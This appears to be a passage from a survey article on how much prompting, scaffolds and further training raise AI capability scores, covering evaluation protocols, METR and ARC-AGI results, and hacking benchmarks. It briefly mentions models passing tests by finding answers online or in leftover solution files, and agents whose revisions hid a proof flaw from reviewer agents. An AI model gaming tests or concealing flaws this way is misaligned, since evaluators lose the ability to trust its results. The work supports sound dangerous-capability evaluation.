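| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | more than 67 (two hard maths and science sets) | about 5 on two easier sets |
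| Fine-tuning on self-written coding puzzles | more than 22 (coding) | no other test |
| InstructGPT | more than 3,900 (following instructions) | more than 130 on three tests, none on many others |

Most of the gains in the survey are above 5 and many are above 20. In a web summary, Davidson and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks", and the last column shows how much that range depends on which benchmarks count as relevant.

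InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is the product of two estimates. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations improved people's ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and training on human feedback then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase did. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and colleagues say they expect combined gains to fall short of the product of the separate gains. They also call this estimate overly optimistic, because the human-feedback training directly optimised the ratings that the test measured.

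### How far to trust the ratios

A compute-equivalent gain compares an enhancement with scaling, so it can be large because the enhancement is strong or because scaling helps little on that task. On one test of multi-step questions, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with about ten times the compute, and the Language Agent Tree Search scaffold beat an earlier agent by 39 points. The estimated gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 30 points, the estimated gain from the same 39-point improvement would have been 20. For the cleaned scientific papers combined with majority voting, the same method gives a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and think they suggest that the straight-line model doesn't fit.

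The ratio can also understate a gain. On a set of algebra questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of a model with 175 billion weights by more than ten points. But that model did worse than one with 52 billion weights, and the formula gave the prompting a gain of 0.05, which would mean it did great harm.

The chain-of-thought estimates in the table come from PaLM. Its largest version had too little training data for its size, which makes scaling look less effective than it is. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from results that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on every dataset of the eight except the algebra questions. Those seven tasks involve less maths than the ones in the original paper, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but the second is a fairer guide to how much the prompt improved general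 question answering.

Gains also change with model size. For chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, PaLM's scores give a gain below 1 at 8 billion weights and about 9 at 62 billion. The pairwise method gives no figure for the 540-billion-weight version because there was no larger PaLM to compare it with. The same is true of the most capable model in any family, which is usually the one safety testers most want to know about.

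The choice of evidence pushes the estimates up as well. Davidson and colleagues used one paper for each enhancement, usually written by its inventors, who may have picked tests that suit it. When a benchmark had several pairs of models to compare, they generally kept the pair with the largest gain. They say they have little confidence in any single figure and more in the overall picture.

The models are now old. Newer ones write out their reasoning without a special prompt, so they already include some of the enhancements in the table. The numbers are still used, though. AISI states on its protocol page that elicitation can match a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, the same range that Davidson and colleagues give at the start of their summary. That range is reasonable evidence that inexpensive techniques greatly improved the models of 2020 to 2023 on suitable tasks, but weak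 evidence of how much a 2026 model could still gain.

### How testers avoid fooling themselves

A tester who tunes a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate the gain. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, whichever prompt it gets, and a tester tries fifty prompts on the same thirty questions. If the results are independent, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the best of the fifty will typically be near 60%. That prompt will seem to add 20 points, but it will still average 40% on new questions.

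AISI's protocol is a checklist meant to make its own teams' elicitation experiments more rigorous and easier to compare. Researchers set a baseline for measuring improvement, choose the type of analysis in advance, and run a small pilot study first. They keep test questions out of the material they tune on, and they report failed attempts as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. The checklist also covers elicitation techniques, such as fixing obvious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting method that might help, including chain of thought. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still changing.

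NAAIMES refers testers to AISI's protocol for detail and describes how to split the questions. Testers read two to five items closely to see how the model behaves. They use 70–80% of the items to compare prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The three sets share no items, and testers don't look at the final set during tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since what matters is having enough items in each set. Holding items back makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 questions leaves about 25 for the final score, and a score of 40% on 25 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so a real gain of 10 points could easily go undetected.

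According to NAAIMES, the same graders must grade every model by the same criteria. Whether prompts and settings should also stay fixed depends on the purpose of the test. A tester comparing two prompts should keep everything else constant, but one measuring what a model can do should adapt the prompt to that model, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. When two models get different prompts, the comparison is fair only if both received similar effort, which is another reason to state the labour budget.

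A model can also score well without having the ability, for example by finding the answers online or in a solution file left in the test environment. NAAIMES advises testers to cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and to read the records of what the model did. None of these precautions guards against a technique nobody on the team thought of. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and suggest a safety buffer, a margin that triggers protective measures early.

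### What published tests leave out

Most readers learn what AI can do from studies that follow no such protocol. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited that literature. It searched an academic index for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 records. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and selected the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

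Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind the tested models were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the index of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

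The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be read gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the rest were tested 180 days before publication. The median was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. It was 3.52 among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index. Papers that state their dates may be more careful in other ways, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that tests typically happen well over 180 days before publication. In that case, much of the lag comes from slow publication, and researchers chose better models than the headline figure suggests.

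Papers report settings even less well, and this finding doesn't depend on any assumption about dates. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that can reason at length before answering, 23 (2.2%) stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. In the full text, 111 of 524 papers (21.2%) did. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools said whether the model had access to any, and 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular model tested.

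Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how omissions could add up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They start from a published score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, including a cheaper model, no reasoning and no tools, to reach 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates from the nearest published comparisons, and four switch to a different model. Those four alone would cut the score to about 29% of its starting value, so the exercise is weak evidence of what the settings do by themselves.

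### How much of the surprise is weak testing

A doctor might read that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, in a paper that tested the small model GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt, and a year later see a system succeed. The change will look sudden to her, but a stronger model may have been available at the time of the test, and the researchers may have left known techniques unused. Either could explain the apparent jump without any new discovery. The audit suggests that many readers are in her position, because abstracts usually omit the details they would need to notice this.

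Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies, so their work doesn't show how often a better test would have changed the answer. One of their results also counts against the idea that outdated models produce most of the reports that AI can't do something. If they did, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found no such difference. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The comparison covers only the choice of model, however, and negative papers might still have used weaker prompts or fewer tools.

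Academic papers also don't represent well the tests that developers and government institutes run before a release, which specialists design to find dangerous abilities. Even specialists leave a testing shortfall. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR experiments in which, on some agent tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than a newer model version did. But a developer that follows AISI's checklist carefully can close much of this shortfall, and the surprises that come from it are avoidable. The overhang is harder to deal with because a checklist can include only known methods. The current one includes chain-of-thought prompting, which a version written when GPT-3 came out in 2020 could not have included.

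## Gains from tools, agent scaffolds and larger computing budgets

A chain-of-thought prompt adds a few sentences to what a model reads, whereas a scaffold controls everything the model reads at every step, which tools it can use, and how long it can work. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

### How a scaffold works

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website has stopped loading. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that describes the task, lists the available tools and explains how to call them. The model outputs a command to display the server's error log. The scaffold runs that command on a real computer, appends the result to the text and sends it all back. With the error message now in the text, the model outputs a command to restart the database. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer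 or uses up its budget.

Every pass through the loop is a separate call to the model, which keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it anything it needs from earlier steps. Each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long task reaches that limit, a simple scaffold deletes the oldest part (truncation), and the model may then repeat a mistake it made an hour earlier. A better scaffold has the model summarise the record and continue from the summary (compaction), or saves the record in a file that the model can search.

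Each part of a scaffold makes up for a particular weakness. Tools supply what the weights don't hold, such as exact arithmetic or recent news. The loop supplies feedback, so a model can fix a program that crashes instead of having to write it correctly in one go. Several attempts help when a model succeeds only some of the time, or when an early wrong guess spoils the rest of an attempt. A judge, usually another call to a model, picks one of the attempts when no automatic check exists. Scaffolds can also split a task among several copies of the model, so that each copy's context contains only its own part of the work and one copy can check another's.

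### METR's experiment of March 2024

In March 2024, METR measured how much a modest extra effort could add to a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair, a simple web game to copy and difficult science questions. Question-and-answer tasks accounted for more than half of the total score. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents.

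METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python programs.
- The chat scaffold switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" scaffold added web browsing, file editing, image input and aids to structured reasoning.
- The most elaborate scaffold also had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which was a copy of the same model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose one of the eight.

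METR ran these scaffolds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It also used the basic scaffold to compare three versions of GPT-4: the base model before post-training, OpenAI's March 2023 release, and the June 2023 update.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools and reward model | 38 ± 6% |

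OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo inside it. METR's own scaffold work added another 8 points, but that gain was not statistically significant, and the true gain could have been zero or about twice as large.

The 25-point gain includes work done both before and after release. The 5% score is for a base model that ordinary customers never used, and the 30% score is for an update released three months after launch. METR quotes percentages only for these two models, so they don't show how much of the gain came in those three months. Only the June update and what outsiders like METR could add count as improvement to GPT-4 after its release.

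METR also ran the same model in two public scaffolds, the August 2023 release of AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold, even though METR had repaired parts of them. A low score with a popular scaffold may therefore reflect faults in the scaffold.

METR took the results as tentative evidence that a competently trained model is hard to improve dramatically. The design partly exaggerates the differences between agents, because METR kept some groups of tasks only if a trial agent had solved at least one task in the group, and spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model. The design also partly understates what was possible, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's customer interface, left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations, and did not focus on dangerous tasks, where developers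 may have left more room for easy improvement. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

### Commercial coding agents in 2026

Companies have since put far more work into scaffolds than METR did. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a model read, edit and run a programmer's files, and each company tunes its product for its own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether these products outperform the scaffolds METR normally uses. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

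In METR's ReAct scaffold, the model takes an action, sees the result, and repeats. Before every action in METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with a better file-editing tool, while Claude Code is a loop that can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both commercial products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds.

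METR resampled its results many times to compare commercial scaffolds with ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference is statistically significant, and METR had also found no major improvement in earlier checks with other models.

The commercial products are designed for a human user who checks in, but METR's tasks have none. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help. METR also says that its adaptation of the two products was still rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI made for Codex, might have done better than plain GPT-5. METR doubts that this version would have more than doubled the time horizon, but a doubling would be a large gain.

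### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

METR's results suggest that once a scaffold has a working loop and basic tools, further refinement adds little, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a missing component can still greatly reduce performance. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses on the same non-public games at six levels of reasoning effort.

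| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

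Even with reasoning switched off, the adapter run scored 34 points higher than the best run under the standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Better memory can save computation, according to OpenAI's account of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model. Without access to its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the rules of the game again before every move. When its reasoning was kept and long records were compacted, its score tripled and it produced a sixth as much output.

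TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a misleading comparison that spread after Astra's launch. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Replacing the model accounts for 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, and changing the harness accounts for the other 37. The harness changes helped the older model less, adding 25 points to Sol's score on the easier public games.

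Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its program writes the current board to a text file, logs every move, and starts a fresh agent whenever the planned moves run out. Each agent searches the log, writes and runs scripts to test its theories of the game, and saves its next moves in a file. The agents wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

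The toolkit's developers made this claim themselves, and it isn't comparable to the official score. They probably used the public games, which also number 25, while the official score comes from the non-public ones. A developer can study public games and adjust the scaffold until it works. The agent could also run code, unlike the human players whose results set the benchmark's scale. ARC Prize makes the same point about Astra's own runs in PRO-LONG, the research scaffold that Strands adapted. Still, if the result holds up even roughly, outsiders using ordinary tools got far more out of a model already on sale than its official score suggested.

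### Many attempts and a judge

ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and has two guesses at applying it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle. Eight come from the puzzle written as text, ten from a picture of it, and eleven from asking the model for a program that performs the transformation. If the early candidates agree, the system stops to save money.

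Three judges, each a call to GPT-5.2, then read all the candidates with their full reasoning. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two answers with the most points become the system's guesses. Land chose this over a majority vote because most candidates tend to agree on a wrong rule on the hardest puzzles. On the public puzzles, the judges recovered 7 more correct answers out of 167 than a majority vote would have, for 13% of the total cost. That gain is about 4 percentage points, so most of the system's lead probably came from producing many varied candidates.

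On ARC Prize's non-public puzzles, Land's system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its extra-high reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90. The scaffold therefore added 20 points at about twenty times the cost. Besides GPT-5.2, the system used Google's Gemini 3 for 7 of its 29 candidates and Claude Opus 4.5 for one. In the official run, unreliable servers added the cost of many failed calls, and privacy settings prevented the system from testing its programs as it wrote them. On the public puzzles, which Land had used to tune the system, it scored 76.1% at about half the price.

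Land reports that asking a model to refine its own answer repeatedly, or to follow a strict reasoning template, made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score. Yet *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, describes refinement loops as the defining theme of the year. A refinement system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two runners-up on Land's leaderboard, at 54.0%. Refinement probably works better when each round brings new information, such as the result of running a program, than when a model only rereads its own reasoning.

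### Several agents on one problem

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician divides a research problem among many agents. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues built it from commercially available Gemini models with no special training (*AI co-mathematician*, 2026). A project coordinator turns the question into goals and starts a separate line of work for each. Each line has its own coordinator, which assigns agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the drafts, and all the agents share files and exchange messages.

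Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, tested the system on the benchmark's hardest tier, problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers could not see them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is mostly built on. It solved three problems that no system had solved before and failed on two that other systems had solved.

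The comparison doesn't isolate the value of having many agents. Epoch's usual harness gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a Python interpreter and a hard token limit, while the co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. The co-mathematician's results on a separate set of 100 research problems do show how tools and agents can help. On a question about tilings, it turned the core of the problem into a logic puzzle and solved it with an existing software library. The models without the scaffold tried to solve it theoretically, which was much harder.

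Agents working together also fail in ways that a single agent doesn't. When an agent couldn't repair a flawed proof, repeated rounds of revision sometimes hid the flaw until the reviewers no longer found it. At other times, the agents never agreed, and their arguments got worse with each round. Zheng and colleagues say users learned to recognise this "death spiral" and to trust the output less.

### Tests of hacking ability

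Scaffolds matter most for safety when a test concerns a dangerous ability. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Its researchers concluded that language models needed much improvement and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers on Google's Project Zero team, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the models had to answer immediately, with no room to reason or try anything out.

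Glazunov and Brand reran the tests with Naptime, their scaffold. It gives a model tools to browse the source code, run Python and watch the program as it runs, then checks automatically whether an answer works. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps. They also reran Meta's original prompt, with one attempt and with up to twenty, which separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the scaffold. These are the average scores, out of 1, in the "buffer overflow" category:

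| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.20, while a single attempt in the scaffold raised it to 0.71. The scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is consistent with other techniques that help only sufficiently capable models. The smaller models struggled partly because the prompt didn't explain the task. Adding one sentence explaining the goal raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 with twenty attempts.

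The gains were smaller in the other category, "advanced memory corruption". GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts was initially 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand found that some of the test programs had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, the score was 0.55, compared with 0.32 for twenty attempts with the original prompt and the same improved method of detecting success. With only one attempt, the model scored 0.32 with the scaffold and 0.26 without it. Glazunov and Brand caution that these exercises always contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is deciding where to look.

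That caution applies to a dispute in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it could find and exploit security flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when he gave them the code from Anthropic's published examples. He argued that the advantage lies in the system around the model. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to hunt for software flaws, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

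According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models in Fort's test found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had highlighted, including one with only 3.6 billion active weights. When Fort gave the models the repaired code, only one reliably recognised that it was safe, and a second did so to a limited extent. Three others reported a flaw in every run. Finding the original flaw is weak evidence of those models' skill, because they gave no sign that they could tell the flawed code from the repaired code.

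*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that Fort's models got detailed help, including which part of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos had found the flaws in full codebases. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Fort replied that the small-model tests were toy experiments, separate from the real discoveries of AISLE's full system. His *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* says that this system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. That is better evidence for the value of a scaffold, but it shows older models matching Mythos only if AISLE's system used older models.

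Vidoc Security, another company, ran a test closer to normal use. The Decoder reports that it connected GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both available before Mythos, to the open-source coding agent OpenCode. Opus 4.6 reproduced Anthropic's finding of a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. Both models found a flaw in the Botan encryption library every time. In wolfSSL, a third piece of software, both located the right part of the code but misunderstood the rule it broke. The tests covered a handful of cases that Anthropic had already made public, so they support only the modest conclusion that models already on sale could have found some of these flaws. Neither set of tests shows that these models could match Mythos in turning flaws into working attacks.

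### What a larger budget buys

Extra computing can go into longer attempts or more of them. More attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on each try at half the tasks in a test and no chance at the other half. One try per task gives a score of 10%. Ten tries give about 45%, and twenty give only about 49%. No number of tries will take the score above 50%. A better scaffold can raise that limit by giving the model some chance on tasks it could never solve before. GPT-4 Turbo's scores with Naptime follow this pattern.

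Using the extra attempts also requires a way to recognise success. Naptime had an automatic checker, while Land had to use judges. Attackers often don't have to build a checker, because they can see whether an attack worked.

The performance of METR's 2024 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. In its 2026 comparison, METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens. Concerned that Claude Code needed more, METR reran the test with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. In Glazunov and Brand's original memory-corruption tests, the Gemini models' scores had not levelled off. Going from 20 attempts to 40 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.68, and doubling the length of each attempt to 32 steps raised it to 0.76.

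*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked token use by agents that train other models. When training a model to solve GSM8K maths problems, the agent made about 90% of its gains in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the first half added 51.8 points and the second 9.8. On harder tasks, the agent used its extra tokens to refine its initial strategy, even when the task called for a different one.

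The gain from a larger budget also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared budgets on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks as a defender. It calculated what completed runs would have scored if they had been stopped at smaller budgets, so differences between runs could not distort the comparison. Success on Cybench rose with spending, while on BOTS v1 the agents that spent the most did not necessarily score highest. Extra spending on Cybench allowed longer exploration and more chances to recover from mistakes. A safety test with a low spending cap may therefore understate offensive ability more than other skills.

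### Do later models absorb what scaffolds added?

Land expects his system's advantage over its best single model to shrink as models improve, and says newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Developers can train a model to do what a scaffold used to make it do, such as plan or check results. If they do this quickly, each scaffold gives only a temporary lead.

Scores on a standard coding benchmark, collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), fit this account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the earlier range covers six scaffolds and the later one only three, split across two models, so some narrowing was likely anyway. The cleanest comparison is within Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6%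 with a far richer one.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a better-controlled test of three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. For scores near 50%, a 0.3% share means that the scaffolds' averages were typically less than 3 points from the overall average. But one model, Inkling, lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one scaffold. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

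Other recent comparisons find large differences between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the agent leaderboard HAL, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the programming scaffold SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold on a set of customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's score varied by up to 0.267, but each combination had only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks.

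The two groups of results are compatible if most of the variation comes from poor scaffolds. SWE-Bench Pro V2 and METR's 2026 experiment compared scaffolds that all suited the task, and found little difference. HAL's large gaps come from running programming work in a scaffold that wasn't built for it, and the low ARC-AGI-3 scores come from a harness without the memory features the models normally use. On this reading, newer models need less help from a scaffold, but a bad one can still make them score well below their ability.

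There may also be a limit to how much of a scaffold's benefit a model can absorb. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a "student" model could learn to do alone what a "teacher" model does with a scaffold. Students of the same size performed worse than their teachers, but larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper explains the gap with a result from complexity theory. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs a token. Some search procedures, such as checking whether a route exists through a system of one-way streets, appear to need more steps, which a scaffold can supply by calling the model repeatedly. The proof depends on an assumption that most theorists believe but nobody has proved, and it covers only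 students that write short reasoning. A model that can write at length can supply many of the missing steps itself.

A released model's weights stay fixed, so only future models can learn to do what a scaffold does. But better models can write better scaffolds for a released model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 0.488 on four benchmarks without one. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat, on all four benchmarks, the full-size GPT-5.4 running without a scaffold. The scaffold supplied some of the skill, because the stronger model had turned part of the reasoning into ordinary program code. A scaffold designed by people still did better where the reasoning was hard to write down as fixed steps.

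## Gains from further training, and whether testing can set a ceiling

Unlike a better scaffold, further training changes the weights themselves, so the gain stays with the model whatever program runs it.

### Two ways to train a finished model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model the same way pretraining does, but on examples of the task done well. The examples can come from people or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's examples is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 by training the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's long written solutions.

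Reinforcement learning needs questions and a way to score answers, but nobody has to write out a good answer. In the usual version for maths and code, the model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight or sixteen, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, the most common algorithm, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

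Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and Aᵢ is the answer's "advantage". If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

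If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the question has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dead zone, because a model most needs to learn from the questions it always fails.

Both methods require the weights or a fine-tuning service that the developer runs. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check answers quickly. Running code takes seconds, but finding out whether a laboratory procedure works can take weeks.

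### What reinforcement learning did for reasoning

Companies used reinforcement learning of this kind to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write long solutions before they answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small public base model with 4 billion weights, on maths problems with checkable answers. Its score rose from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 harder problems from the AIME, an American maths competition.

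The trained model also wrote longer answers on AIME, averaging 6,504 tokens against the base model's 3,248, and used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per answer against 0.3. Words like "Wait" often introduce a check of the previous step. Researchers disagree about whether the training gave the model a new ability or only made it use an existing one more often.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

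Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights and were tested on maths, coding and questions about images. The measure was pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

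A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved in GSM8K, and for five of the six it solved on the AIME. The researchers also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers itself, but they checked this on only two problems.

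Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same gain without training. Their method, power sampling, draws complete answers with probability proportional to the base model's probability raised to a power. Suppose a model gives one answer beginning with "A" a probability of 40% and three answers beginning with "B" 20% each. Ordinary sampling starts with "B" 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for the "A" answer and 0.04 for each of the others, so the "A" answer comes up 57% of the time.

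Lowering the temperature, a standard setting that favours more likely tokens, sharpens each choice separately. In this example it would compare 0.6² with 0.4² at the first token and favour "B" even more strongly. Power sampling, by contrast, can choose a less likely first step that leads to a very likely complete answer. Exact power sampling is impractical, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly picks a random point in the answer, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to its probability. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

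| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone, which anyone could have done, recovered 67%. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore came from comparing the trained model with a base model that was sampled poorly. The coding column is a less fair comparison, because the reinforcement learning used only maths.

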